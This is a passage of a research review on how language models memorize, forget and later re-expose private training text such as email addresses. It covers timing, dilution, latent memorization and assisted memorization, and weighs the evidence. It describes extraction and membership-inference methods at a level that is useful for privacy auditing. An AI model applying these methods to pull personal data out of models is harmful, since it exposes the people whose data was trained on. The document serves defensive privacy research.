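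Hubble gives better evidence of how timing affects whether a model retains a given text, because it controlled when the model trained on that text. In an ordinary run, the examples a model memorizes early may be unusually predictable or may keep reappearing, and either would help the model retain them. But Hubble tested timing only on small models, with a single run for each period. Larger models memorize more from the same number of copies, and in Pythia they also retained memorized text for longer. Text seen only in the first quarter of training might therefore not disappear as completely from a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

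### Diluting private text

Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early in the training data and diluting it by training on a larger corpus.

The evidence for dilution comes from the perturbed versions of the main models with eight billion weights, which received the same insertions but trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. On nearly every test, memorization in the longer run rose more slowly as the number of copies increased. A text with 256 copies appeared about once every 390 million tokens in the shorter run and once every 2 billion in the longer one, so the model had more time to forget it between copies.

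The researchers conclude that the risk depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. Their comparison supports the idea that risk rises with this relative frequency, but it doesn't show that five times as much other text exactly offsets five times as many copies.

Dilution is also less useful in practice than it sounds. Hubble held the private text fixed while adding other text, but a company that enlarges its web crawl will usually collect more personal data too, including further copies of what it already has. Companies also tend to train larger models on larger corpora, and larger models memorize more. In the table above, the larger model scored almost as high with 16 copies as the smaller one did with 64.

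Still, dilution has one advantage over ordering, which is that a developer can do it without knowing where the private text is.

### Text from the cooldown

Hubble's runs had no separate mid-training stage. *Studying Memorization Dynamics in Large Language Models Across Pre-Training*, a short paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, followed a model that had one, OLMo 2 13B, through pre-training, mid-training (also called the cooldown) and the merging of several cooldown runs. At each stage it measured the likelihood of training sequences and whether prompting with a prefix could extract them.

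Data from the cooldown were significantly more extractable than earlier data, even though the model had trained on them fewer times. The paper interprets this as a strong recency bias, in which the model effectively forgets earlier text during a long run. This result agrees with Hubble's and comes from a model 13 times as large and a much longer run.

However, cooldown data differ from earlier data in more than timing, and some of the specialized material may be easier to reproduce. Hubble could rule out such differences because it placed the same texts at different points in training, and the two studies together are more convincing than either alone.

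Ai2 merged mid-training runs, which it calls "ingredients", into OLMo 2 13B (*Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, 2026). The workshop paper's less expected result is that training text was often easier to extract from the merged model than from any of its ingredients, even though the merged model's loss suggested that it had overfitted its training data less than they had.

One possible explanation is that loss averages over all tokens, while an extraction test fails if a single token is wrong. Suppose one ingredient gives 49 tokens of a 50-token suffix a probability of 0.95. It gives the remaining token only 0.4 and a wrong token 0.5 at that position. A second ingredient has the same problem at a different position. Greedy decoding would fail on both. If merging evened out the probabilities so that every correct token had 0.9, greedy decoding would produce the whole suffix. But the mean log-likelihood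 would be worse, at −0.11 instead of −0.07.

In this example, a single sampled attempt would produce the suffix 3.2% of the time from either ingredient and 0.5% from the merged model. The apparent increase in risk would therefore depend on greedy decoding. Whatever the cause in OLMo 2 13B, a developer can't infer a merged model's extractability from its loss or from tests of its ingredients.

### Why timing mattered less in OLMo 2 1B

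Banaei and colleagues found almost no difference between early and late documents at the end of OLMo 2 1B's mid-training. Hubble's timing models are about the same size as OLMo 2 1B and used the same batch size, around 2.1 million tokens, so neither factor explains why the results differ.

The learning rate is one possible explanation. It fell to zero in OLMo 2's mid-training, but in Hubble it followed a cosine curve down to only a tenth of its peak. A rough calculation from Hubble's schedule gives an average learning rate of about 87% of the peak in the first quarter of training and 15% in the last.

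If the immediate effect of a text is proportional to the learning rate, first-quarter text in Hubble would start with about six times the effect of last-quarter text. Assuming that the late text hardly faded, the early text would end with a smaller effect only if the model forgot more than five-sixths of it. That much forgetting is quite plausible, because the earliest documents in OLMo 2 lost about four-fifths of their effect in fewer than 24,000 steps, and Hubble's first-quarter text had at least 36,000 steps of training after it. A moderately longer run could be enough to turn a near-tie into a clearly larger effect for late text.

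The shape of the schedule can't fully explain the outcome, though. In OpenAI's fine-tuning experiments, which also used a cosine schedule, codes placed late in training were the hardest to recover. The outcome seems to depend on how much weaker the late updates are and how much of the early text the model forgets, and both vary between runs.

Duplication probably makes the difference in Hubble easier to see. The OLMo 2 comparison used documents that appeared once, and their log-likelihood changed by about 0.02 nats per token, whereas Hubble's forgetting curves used texts with 256 copies. Repetition does not necessarily favour late text, but it can make text probable enough that forgetting determines whether anyone can extract it. If a ten-token email address has a mean log-likelihood of −0.05 per token, the model produces it in 61% of sampled attempts, compared with 0.7% at −0.5.

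The two experiments also covered different stages. Hubble's insertions began when the weights were still close to random, while OLMo 2 1B had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. Banaei and colleagues compared documents within mid-training, whereas the OLMo 2 13B study compared the cooldown with the pre-training before it. Cooldown text could be much more extractable than earlier text even if its position within the cooldown makes little difference.

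Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations with fairly little compute, since each 1-billion-weight Hubble run on 100 billion tokens took about 36 hours on 32 graphics processors. Repeating the first-quarter and last-quarter runs with a learning rate that falls to zero would show how much of Hubble's result depends on the learning-rate schedule.

### Early placement as a safeguard

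A developer who can find private text well enough to move it to an early point in pre-training could delete it instead. For the plumber's address, deletion is clearly better.

Ordering the data makes more sense for whole sources that are useful but contain personal details, such as court judgments. A developer could train on all the judgments early, without identifying every name in them, and keep the end of the run for text with little personal information. This may reduce performance somewhat, since developers use the last stages for the data they most want the model to learn from. Ordering pre-training data also doesn't protect personal data in post-training, which always comes late in training.

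Placing sensitive text early in training doesn't protect it if the same details appear again later. Wei and colleagues state their result for text without "continued exposure", which is hard to ensure with web data because even reworded copies count. When the researchers trained a model with eight billion weights on differently worded versions of each biography, it could still pick the correct detail from a list of candidates 89% of the time, given the rest of the biography, compared with 100% for exact copies. A developer would therefore have to keep paraphrases out of the later data as well, and ordinary deduplication may not catch them.

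The safeguard also depends on forgotten text staying forgotten. Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds on memorization, and their results support this. The main perturbed models could not produce a person's ID code when prompted with only the person's name, but they could complete it from the full biography and choose it from a list. The text from the first quarter could also have left traces that these tests did not detect.

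If such traces remain, further training might make the text extractable again. Leybzon and Kervadec found that some examples were repeatedly forgotten and memorized again, though additional copies of the examples in the data could explain some of these cases. A developer relying on early placement would therefore need to retest the early text after each further round of training.

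## Whether forgotten text is really gone

In the Hubble experiments, text from the first quarter of training left no measurable memorization at the end. Whether that text was really gone depends on what "forgotten" means. Suppose a model trained on the plumber's forum post long ago and no longer completes it with his email address. Any of these could be true:

- The address is no longer extractable, but the model still gives it a higher probability than it would have without training on the post.
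- The address has lost this likelihood advantage, so its probability is the same as in an identical model that never trained on the post.
- The model has lost all information about the post, so nothing anyone could do with the weights would reveal whether the post was in the training data.

Losing all information about a training example is a very strict condition. Differential privacy would guarantee it only if ε and δ were both zero, and then the model could learn nothing from any of its data. Most experiments measure whether text can be extracted or how much likelihood the model assigns to it, and researchers infer from this what the weights still contain. So one group could report that models forget training examples, while another reported recovering seemingly forgotten text by adding random noise to the weights.

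### When attacks stop working

*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) defines forgetting by the declining success of a privacy attack. A training method (A, α, k)-forgets an example if, k steps after the example was last used in training, attack A succeeds on it at a rate of at most α. If the attack guesses whether an example was in the training data, an α of 50% means it does no better than a coin toss.

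To measure this, the researchers trained pairs of models on the same data and gave one model in each pair some extra examples. They then continued training both models on the ordinary data and repeatedly tested how well an attack could tell which one had received the extra examples. In some experiments, the researchers included the extra examples from the start and later removed them, which resembles pre-training followed by fine-tuning. In others, the model saw them only at one chosen step, which resembles a single pass through a large corpus.

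Researchers inserted images ten times each at one step of an image classifier's training. They then measured the precision of an attack that flags images as training data, meaning the share of flagged images that had really been in training. Precision took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70%. For images inserted once, it was already below 70% after 200 steps. Images inserted just before a tenfold cut in the learning rate stayed detectable longer than those inserted just after it, because the later updates were too small to overwrite them quickly.

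For speech and language models, the researchers inserted canaries, which are invented secrets drawn at random from a known set. They then ranked all the possible secrets by how well the model predicted each one, and calculated

score = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

A secret halfway down the ranking scores 1, about what guessing would give, and each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. In a speech recognition model, canaries with 20 copies in the training data scored 14.0 when the researchers removed them. After 10,000 more steps they scored 5.6, which made them about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps they scored about 2, still slightly more than canaries the model had never been trained on.

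The language model had 110 million weights, and its canaries were random tokens, each copied 1 to 100 times in a single batch. Their scores reached about 2 and fell back to 1 within 10,000 steps. But a score of 2 only places a canary in the top quarter of the ranking. The model had barely memorized the canaries, so this experiment is weak evidence about text that could once be extracted.

### What the attacker knows

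Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that a failed attack cannot prove forgetting, and one of their experiments shows why. If training is deterministic, someone who has all the data and knows the order of the batches can repeat the run with and without a particular example, then check which result matches the real model. On a small classifier of clothing images, this attack still detected examples inserted in the fifth pass through the data with 97% accuracy after 95 passes. The weights therefore still depended on those examples, even though an attacker who did not know the order steadily lost the ability to detect them.

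The researchers also proved that random order causes forgetting in a much simpler problem, estimating the average of normally distributed data by gradient descent. Two runs start from the same point, and the first step uses an example v in one run and its opposite, −v, in the other. Both then train on random examples. After k further steps, the Rényi divergence of order a, a measure of how easily someone could tell the two sets of possible results apart, is at most

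(2a / k) × vᵀΣ⁻¹v,

where Σ describes the spread of the data and vᵀΣ⁻¹v is larger for more unusual examples. Doubling the amount of later training halves this limit but never brings it to zero.

A language model's developer knows the order of its training data, but repeating a whole pre-training run would be extremely expensive, and small hardware differences would make the copies diverge. The attacker would also need to have the text already, so the method could confirm that the plumber's post was in the training data but would not reveal his address to a stranger.

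A test that needs less compute can also find traces of early text if the developer prepares for it. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo 2 1B on 210 billion tokens and added random noise to the model's internal representation of some of the training text. Because they knew the noise, they could later test for it as a watermark. At a 1% false-positive rate, they detected watermarked text from throughout training more often than chance, though they detected late text more often than early text. In the same run, the likelihood of individual batches jumped just after the model trained on them, and much of that gain then disappeared. A large drop in likelihood therefore doesn't rule out a surviving trace, at least for watermarked text.

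Forgetting can also fail when an attacker doesn't know the order of the training data. Jagielski and colleagues showed this with k-means, a method that sorts data into a fixed number of clusters. Their data formed three groups, but they set the method to find only two, so it merged the middle group with one of its neighbours. A single outlier from the middle group determined which neighbour, and adding more data did not change the result. An attacker could tell with 97% accuracy whether the outlier had been in the data.

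An early training example can permanently affect a k-means model because k-means can settle into several different solutions, and that example can decide which one. Neural networks also have many possible solutions, so one document could in principle permanently affect a language model. The researchers did not see this in their neural networks, though they suggest that existing attacks may be poor at exploiting it.

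### A floor under the forgetting curve

In the same year, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues found in *Memorization Without Overfitting* that forgetting slowed and seemed to stop. They interrupted training on a collection of Wikipedia articles, trained the model once on a held-out set of similar text, and then resumed ordinary training. They measured how often the model ranked the correct next token first. On the held-out text, this accuracy fell quickly, then levelled off at what they call the forgetting baseline. The baseline was higher for larger models. In the smallest model, it was nearly the same whether the model saw the held-out text during the 14th, 39th or 63rd pass through the training data.

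A high baseline can reflect either text that a model has retained or its general ability to predict text. Larger models predict unfamiliar text better, so their baseline would be higher even if they had retained nothing. To separate the two, the researchers would have to subtract the model's accuracy on similar text it had never trained on. Training on the held-out text several times raised the baseline by around a percentage point, which is some evidence of real retention.

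Tirumala and colleagues also noticed that in many experiments the probability the model gave the text kept falling after accuracy had levelled off. A token can lose probability and still rank first, so greedy extraction may succeed at two checkpoints even if the text became much less likely between them.

### Recovering text with random noise

In *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) studied text that should be especially easy to forget, choosing sequences that Pythia 1B and another open model, Amber 7B, had trained on only once, early in training. They also required the sequences to be complex, meaning a compression program could not shrink them below 80% of their original length. They prompted each checkpoint with 32 tokens and counted the edits needed to turn its greedy output into the true next 64 tokens.

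The number of edits fluctuated between checkpoints with no overall trend. Increases and decreases were about equally common, and the spread did not grow over time as it would in a random walk. Duan and colleagues concluded that a sequence's memorization status is largely fixed after its first exposure, and that later training mainly changes whether the model outputs the sequence.

The measurements don't support a conclusion that broad. Most of the sequences were not memorized at either of the first two Pythia checkpoints, so a flat average is weak evidence about the few that were. Edit counts can also miss a drop in probability. Lesci and colleagues measured log-likelihood in Pythia and found that the average effect of training on a text faded over about 25,000 steps.

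Duan and colleagues also tested sequences that seemed forgotten and then came back. At step 10,000 of Pythia's training, the model's output for each of these sequences needed more than 50 edits to match the true text, but at some point in the next 10,000 steps it needed fewer than 10. The researchers returned to the step-10,000 checkpoint and changed every weight by a small random number drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.002. They did this 200 times for each sequence and kept the output closest to the true text.

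After this treatment, the earlier checkpoint's output was about as close to the selected sequences as the step-19,000 checkpoint's. Adding noise to the later checkpoint made little difference. The researchers argue that the text was in the weights all along, which they call latent memorization, and that further training brought it out as random noise did.

They ran three controls:

| Control | Result |
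|---|---|
| Sequences the model had trained on but did not reproduce in this period, with the same noise | Not recovered |
| Sequences the model had not yet trained on, with the same noise | Not recovered |
| The selected sequences without noise, sampled 200 times at each of four temperatures | Not reliably recovered |

Keeping the best of 200 attempts makes success much more likely. If each attempt had a 1% chance of working, at least one of the 200 would work 87% of the time. But the sequences that did not come back also had 200 attempts, so the number of attempts cannot explain the whole difference, and noise does not bring out just any text.

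The controls are also evidence against the claim that models retain everything. The noise had almost the same effect on sequences the model had seen once but not reproduced as on sequences it had never seen, so the test found no sign of that exposure.

### Stored text or a good guess

The model already assigned much higher probabilities to the selected sequences than to the controls, and Duan and colleagues propose using this difference to detect latent memorization. But a high probability may mean only that a text is easy to predict. Because the researchers chose sequences that the model would later reproduce, they would have picked up predictable text whether or not the model had memorized it.

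Suppose a model gives 63 tokens of a 64-token passage a probability of 0.8 each. It gives the remaining token 0.4 and a wrong token at that position 0.5. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token and may then diverge from the passage. A little noise could reverse the order of those two probabilities and let greedy decoding produce the whole passage, even if the model had never trained on it. Sampling each token according to its probability would produce the passage only about once in three million tries. A low temperature, which favours likely tokens more strongly, would produce it far more often, so the result of a sampling control depends heavily on the temperatures chosen.

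The published examples add to this doubt. One is a website disclaimer that neither of the later checkpoints shown completes correctly. The step-15,000 checkpoint repeats the site's name from the prompt, then continues with the wrong text. Another is an automated chat message directing Spanish speakers to a different channel. *Uncovering Latent Memories* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, includes a standard open-access licence. The researchers excluded sequences with an exact match of 30 or more tokens elsewhere in the data, but a template whose names or dates change more often than every 30 tokens could pass this filter many times.

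Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) examined this kind of error in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. In a sample of sequences that Pythia 6.9B reproduced, 94% occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. The researchers checked the other 6% by hand and classified 54% of these as templates, 21% as variants of other text, 17% as regular patterns such as number sequences, and 8% as combinations of common phrases. Either their search had missed copies of a sequence, or a checkpoint from before the sequence appeared could already produce it.

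They then inserted new passages, once each, into the training of a Pythia 6.9B checkpoint. With batches of 128 sequences, the model reproduced at most about 12 tokens of a passage on average, and about five when they shuffled the passage's tokens. Larger batches reduced the memorized length, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024. One exposure therefore probably did not teach the much smaller Pythia 1B an arbitrary 64-token sequence, although it could have made an already predictable one slightly easier to produce.

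The same problem appears in a newer experiment. In one of Bordt and Pawelczyk's tests, the retrained OLMo 2 1B completed 74.4% of the texts word for word, although it had never trained on an exact copy of any of them. That rate applies only to the texts in this test, and the training data may have contained close variants of them. Still, the result means that reproducing a long passage exactly is not enough to show that the model stored that particular copy.

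Duan and colleagues needed to compare their selected sequences with unseen ones that had the same initial probabilities, the same kinds of content and the same number of edits at step 10,000. Cooper and colleagues require this sort of matched comparison for any claim of memorization. The unseen sequences that Duan and colleagues used had much lower probabilities than the selected ones, so they did not provide this control.

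Researchers could get a clearer answer by training two copies of a model from the same checkpoint. Only one copy would train on a set of new texts, and then both would continue on identical data. Once neither copy produced the texts, researchers could add the same 200 sets of noise to each copy's weights. If the noise recovered 30 texts from the copy trained on them and 28 from the other, only about two recoveries would be evidence of stored text. If it recovered 30 from the first and none from the second, the case for latent memorization would be strong.

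Without such a comparison, text that comes and goes between checkpoints is also hard to interpret. Leybzon and Kervadec found 4,538 sequences that OLMo 7B produced three-quarters of the way through training but not at the next checkpoint. All but 102 came back later. The model may not have stored them reliably, however. About 27 checkpoints remained, so if each sequence had an independent 13% chance of appearing at each one, only about 2% would never return. Later copies in the training data could also have restored some, because the researchers removed duplicates from their sample but not from the whole corpus. Still, the result shows that failing an extraction test at one checkpoint is poor evidence that the model has permanently forgotten a sequence.

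### Facts that a model can no longer reach

Fine-tuning experiments give better evidence that models keep information they appear to have forgotten. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model's accuracy on one task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of starting another. The researchers took copies of the model saved at different points in the second task, retrained them on half of the first task's data, and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the copy from the end of the second task. Since the retraining data did not contain the answers to the test, the model must have kept most of them.

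Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, offer an explanation that distinguishes a shared loss of access, which affects many facts at once and is reversible, from the slow erosion of individual facts, which is permanent. In a pre-trained language model, they restored old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update made during fine-tuning. One shared direction could hardly contain the details of many separate facts, so this result is much stronger evidence that the facts were still in the other weights than a best-of-200 search with random noise would be.

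Recall of verbatim text may also depend on shared mechanisms. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* reports that, in Pythia models with up to one billion weights, altering a single attention head could stop the model from reproducing the memorized sequences in the sample. An attention head is a small component that determines which earlier tokens influence a prediction. One head probably did not store all of those sequences, so the change may have blocked access to text stored elsewhere. The researchers did not establish how robust the effect was, and a developer could not assume that such a change had deleted the text.

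These results are hard to apply to the plumber's address. The fine-tuning experiments tested facts that the models had learned well enough to recall, and the Pythia sample contained only sequences that were extractable from the finished model. A post that the model saw once may never have been learned that well. The OLMo 2 experiments are a better guide to such a post. In those experiments, the likelihood advantage shrank but did not disappear.

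## Email addresses that become extractable later

Later training could build on even a small trace of an old post. Borkar and colleagues found that a model did not output some email addresses just after training on them, but did after training on other text. They call this assisted memorization. Ordinary fine-tuning was enough to bring out the addresses, whereas researchers in the latent memorization experiments recovered text by adding random noise to the weights.

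### Fine-tuning with a test at every checkpoint

The researchers ran their main experiments on GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. They also fine-tuned Gemma 2B, Llama 3 8B and three smaller GPT-2 models. To make the training text, they inserted addresses from the Enron emails into passages of WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Each address occurred once in the dataset. For GPT-2-XL, they also made a second version that used records of congressional hearings instead of the Wikipedia text.

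The learning rate rose for 500 steps and then fell linearly to zero. The researchers saved a checkpoint after every 10% of training and ran each experiment five times, with a different data order each time.

At each checkpoint, the researchers gave the model 25,000 prompts, each a ten-token string from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The model continued each prompt for 256 tokens by greedy decoding. A program then searched the outputs for email addresses and checked whether they appeared in the training data. This check is necessary because models often make up addresses. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) notes that a model asked to continue "please send an email to" almost always writes something that looks like an address, whether or not it exists.

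The prompts had nothing to do with Enron or its employees, so the test measures what comes out by accident.

### One address through six checkpoints

Borkar and colleagues sort the extracted addresses into four categories:

- Immediate: the address is extractable at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it.
- Retained: the address is extractable at one checkpoint and still extractable at the next.
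- Forgotten: the address is extractable at one checkpoint but not at the next.
- Assisted: the address is not extractable at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it, but becomes extractable at a later one.

Suppose an invented Enron employee, Nora Tillman, has an address that begins "nora.tillman". Its history might look like this:

| Checkpoint | Training since the previous checkpoint | Does the address come out? | Category |
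|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The passage with Tillman's address | No | None yet |
| 2 | Text with no similar names | No | None yet |
| 3 | Addresses of another Nora and another Tillman | Yes | Assisted |
| 4 | Text with no similar names | Yes | Retained |
| 5 | Text with no similar names | No | Forgotten |
| 6 | The address of a third Tillman | Yes | Extracted again |

If the address had been extractable at checkpoint 1, it would have counted as immediate memorization. Its return at checkpoint 6 also matches the experiments, in which some forgotten addresses became extractable again after the model trained on text that shared fragments with them. A company that audited and released checkpoint 5 would find nothing, but a customer who fine-tuned that model on a staff directory might make the address extractable again.

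### How often addresses emerged late

Immediate memorization was most common near the start of training, especially in larger models. Assisted memorization later overtook it, with a mean rate of 0.03 compared with 0.01 for immediate memorization. Borkar and colleagues report that assisted memorization accounted for as much as a third of the total in some settings. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2B and the version with congressional hearings showed similar trends, but the effect was weaker in the smaller GPT-2 models.

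These figures do not show that an older address is at greater risk than a new one. By the last of ten checkpoints, nine-tenths of the addresses are old enough to count as assisted, and only the newest tenth can count as immediate. The paper does not specify what the two rates are fractions of. If both are fractions of all the addresses, the assisted rate of 0.03 averages about 0.003 for each of the nine older tenths, compared with 0.01 for the newest tenth. The falling learning rate also reduces immediate memorization late in training.

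At those rates, a late audit that covered only the newest data would miss about three-quarters of the newly extractable addresses.

Assisted memorization was about as durable as immediate memorization. The forgetting rates were:

| Model and text | Immediate | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, Wikipedia | 12.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-2-XL, congressional hearings | 16.1% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 2B, Wikipedia | 18.1% | 20.7% |
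| Llama 3 8B, Wikipedia | 14.5% | 16.7% |

Borkar and colleagues point out that 25,000 prompts may fail to extract some memorized addresses, and say this would only make them underestimate the leakage. That is true of the total, but an address memorized immediately can also be miscounted as assisted if the test misses it at the first checkpoint and finds it later. Suppose a model memorizes an address at once and keeps it memorized, and each of ten tests has an independent 20% chance of finding it. The address would count as immediate 20% of the time and as assisted 69% of the time.

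But in that case, an address extracted at one checkpoint would be missed at the next 80% of the time. The measured forgetting rates were far lower, so random misses probably explain few of the assisted cases. Many of these addresses may, however, have already been close to extractable at the first checkpoint and needed only a small change in the model.

### Changing the text that came next

An address might become extractable late only because the model needs more training of any kind. To test this, the researchers chose four assisted addresses and used a binary search between checkpoints to find when each became extractable. They then retrained the model seven times for each address, from the point at which it had first trained on the address to the point of extraction, using text it had not yet seen.

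The address became extractable in 10 of 28 trials (35.7%). More training usually didn't expose the address, but it sometimes did so even without the original text. The rate is very uncertain because there were so few trials. Even if all 28 were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 55%.

In a larger test, the researchers took each assisted address and returned to the checkpoint before it emerged. They deleted every sequence containing the names in the address from the next portion of training data, then retrained the model up to the next checkpoint. After retraining, the model no longer produced 167 of the 177 addresses.

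Some of those addresses would probably have stopped being extractable after any change to the training text. If all 177 had behaved like the four in the smaller test, about 63 would still have been extractable after training on entirely different text. Only 10 were, which suggests that the overlapping names mattered. A more direct test would be to delete the same amount of text without regard to names, but the paper does not report one.

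The 177 cases come from 30 checkpoints, and the paper describes some of its results as coming from three passes through the data. A model may therefore have trained on an address up to three times, even though the dataset contained it once. During a second or third pass, the filter would also delete the address itself, so it would be unsurprising if the address could not then be extracted. The smaller test avoids this problem because its replacement text came from the unseen part of the dataset. Its ten successes are better evidence that other text can make an address extractable, although they involve only four addresses.

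The researchers also examined why one address is extracted and another with the same first name is not. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on 192 assisted addresses and a sample of 886 addresses that had not been extracted. Its main inputs were n-gram overlaps, which count the runs of two, three or four consecutive tokens that an address shares with other training text. It also used how many times the surname and the domain appeared.

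The classifier had a precision of 0.937 and a recall of 0.874. The largest weight by far, 7.03, was for two-token overlaps with the text used in training between the last two checkpoints. Going from no overlap to the highest observed overlap multiplied the odds of extraction by about 1,100, with the other inputs fixed. Overlap with older text had a negative weight. The individual weights may not be reliable because the inputs are closely related, but recent overlap clearly helped the classifier.

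A developer could calculate the same overlaps before a fine-tuning run, because it has both the old data and the new. But it should expect more false alarms than these results suggest, because the researchers used only three non-memorized addresses for every assisted one.

Ordinary deduplication would not remove this kind of overlap, since two addresses that share a surname are not duplicates. Researchers at Imperial College London have found that models can retain sensitive information even after developers remove exact duplicates, according to Ntumba's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*.

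### Recall or a good guess

The importance of overlapping names also suggests a less worrying explanation. After training on another Nora, another Tillman and many Enron addresses, a model could correctly guess "nora.tillman" without having memorized it. The address would seem to emerge late because the model learned its parts late. Deleting those names from the training data would prevent the guess, and the overlap in names would predict which addresses the model could guess.

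Mireshghallah (2025), one of the co-authors, gives an example of such recombination in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment Through the Lens of Non-verbatim Memorization*. A model that has trained on addresses for a John McCarthy and an Elizabeth Smith might then output one for an Elizabeth McCarthy. If a real Elizabeth McCarthy were in the dataset, the test would count her address as extracted.

Such matches need not be rare. Suppose the fine-tuning data contain 200 first names and 200 surnames, and 1,000 of the 40,000 possible combinations are real addresses. If a model combined names at random, about ten of every 400 different combinations would be real addresses. The GPT-2-XL output samples that Borkar and colleagues published do include some addresses that were not in the training data as well as some that were. But some of the real addresses are from companies other than Enron, and to produce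 those by chance, a model would have had to get the company right as well as the name.

Enron's own addresses are unusually easy to guess because most join the first name and surname with a dot. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) excluded them for this reason from a similar study, *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* When the prompt contained five examples from the same domain, the largest model they tested, with 2.7 billion weights, produced 37% of the remaining 3,238 addresses. A simple rule for combining names still did better, producing 47%.

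They also measured how much of the model's success came from guessing. With a prompt that gave the person's name but not the domain, the model produced 1.24% of addresses in its training data and 0.19% of those outside it. Guessing would therefore account for about 15% of the correct answers. That share applies only to their prompt and selection of addresses, and it would probably be higher for addresses at Enron.

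More recent work suggests that guessing has inflated many reports of leaked addresses. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested pre-trained models in 32 languages and measured how much of each address the prompt already revealed, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the largest model, prompts averaged 0.90 when it completed the address correctly and 0.50 when it did not. When the prompt contained few clues, success fell to nearly zero. With strong clues, models could reconstruct even addresses they had never trained on.

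That criticism does not apply directly to the 25,000 web prompts, because they did not supply anyone's name. But the clues could come from the fine-tuning text, since training on many addresses with the same surname makes that surname more likely in any output.

### What the base-model check rules out

Before fine-tuning, Borkar and colleagues gave the base models the same prompts and confirmed that they produced none of the addresses. This makes it unlikely that a fine-tuned model was repeating what its base model already produced for those prompts. The check doesn't measure how well a model could guess addresses once fine-tuning had taught it the names and the format.

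The Enron emails have been public for years, so newer models may have memorized some of the addresses in pre-training. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested chat models on 200 real addresses after removing those that followed an obvious pattern. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 31 of the addresses before further training and 74 after reinforcement learning on factual questions that contained no personal data. An address that a fine-tuned Llama 3 produces could similarly come from pre-training rather than from its one occurrence in the fine-tuning data.

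Zhang and Mireshghallah also tested 100 decoys, which were invented addresses that do not appear in the Enron emails. The model produced none of them at any point in training, which is evidence that it was not simply guessing the real addresses. However, each decoy combined part of a name with two arbitrary digits, so the decoys may have been harder to guess than the real addresses, which would make them a poor matched control.

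For assisted memorization, the most useful controls would be real-looking addresses that the researchers kept out of training. They could draw up a large set with similar names, formats and domains, then randomly choose half to insert into the data. After the same fine-tuning and the same 25,000 prompts, the effect of training on an address would be

share of inserted addresses that emerge late − share of held-out addresses that emerge.

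If the model generated 3% of the inserted addresses and 2.5% of the held-out ones, guessing would explain most of the apparent assisted memorization. If it generated none of the held-out ones, the original interpretation would be much stronger.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind in *Sleeping Secrets*. They gave identical further fine-tuning to a model that had previously trained on a set of Enron addresses and to one that had not. The number of addresses the first model produced rose from 42 to 63 out of 100, while the second model's number stayed at 13. The 13 give an estimate of how many addresses a model can guess, and the difference between the two models is good evidence that earlier exposure can affect what a model produces after later fine-tuning. The experiment did not follow individual addresses from checkpoint to checkpoint, so it can't show what share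 of the cases in Borkar and colleagues' study were guesses.

Testing addresses with random digits, like the plumber's 4471, would also separate recall from guessing. If such addresses still became extractable after the model trained on similar names, the model would almost certainly have kept the digits from the original exposure. Because the existing experiments rely on common names, they may also overstate the risk to an address like the plumber's, while fairly representing the risk to someone whose employer uses a standard format.

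### Scale and replication

The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion weights, and the datasets were tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in pre-training. The researchers also inserted addresses throughout the text, so later training data was much more likely to include a related address than ordinary web pages would be. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer emails might create similar conditions. Fewer addresses might become extractable when a model is updated on general text with little personal data.

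The results cover only email addresses, which often contain a person's name. Phone numbers and medical details are less predictable, and overlap with other people's data may affect them differently. Borkar and colleagues expect their methods to work on other personal data with small changes, but did not test this. The fixed prompts and greedy decoding also determined which addresses counted as hidden at each checkpoint.

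No independent group appears to have repeated the checkpoint-by-checkpoint experiment. *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (Joshi, Borkar and Smith, 2025), a later paper from the same university group, used Enron data to test a method that reduced the extraction rate by about 80%, but it does not confirm how often addresses become extractable later in training. Zhang and Mireshghallah's work supports the broader finding that unrelated training can make memorized addresses extractable, although it used reinforcement learning and shares a co-author with the original study.

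Further training can also make email addresses harder to extract. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) describes an 8-billion-weight diffusion model, which fills in missing tokens over several steps instead of always writing from left to right. The researchers fine-tuned it on Enron emails and then on general instructions. After the second stage, all four extraction methods they tried recovered a smaller share of the email addresses, while three of them recovered about the same share of phone numbers or slightly more. The instruction data may have contained few names that overlapped with the addresses, which would fit Borkar and colleagues' explanation. But the study compared totals before and after, and a lower total could still include individual addresses that became extractable for the first time.

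## Adding and removing personal data when a model is updated

In the experiments on assisted memorization, one model kept training on more text. A company updating a model may instead retrain an earlier version on different data, perhaps because new users have agreed to share their messages or former users have asked it to delete theirs. These changes can affect the privacy of people whose own data stayed the same. Anyone who kept the previous version can also compare it with the new one to look for added or deleted data.

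### Adding more addresses

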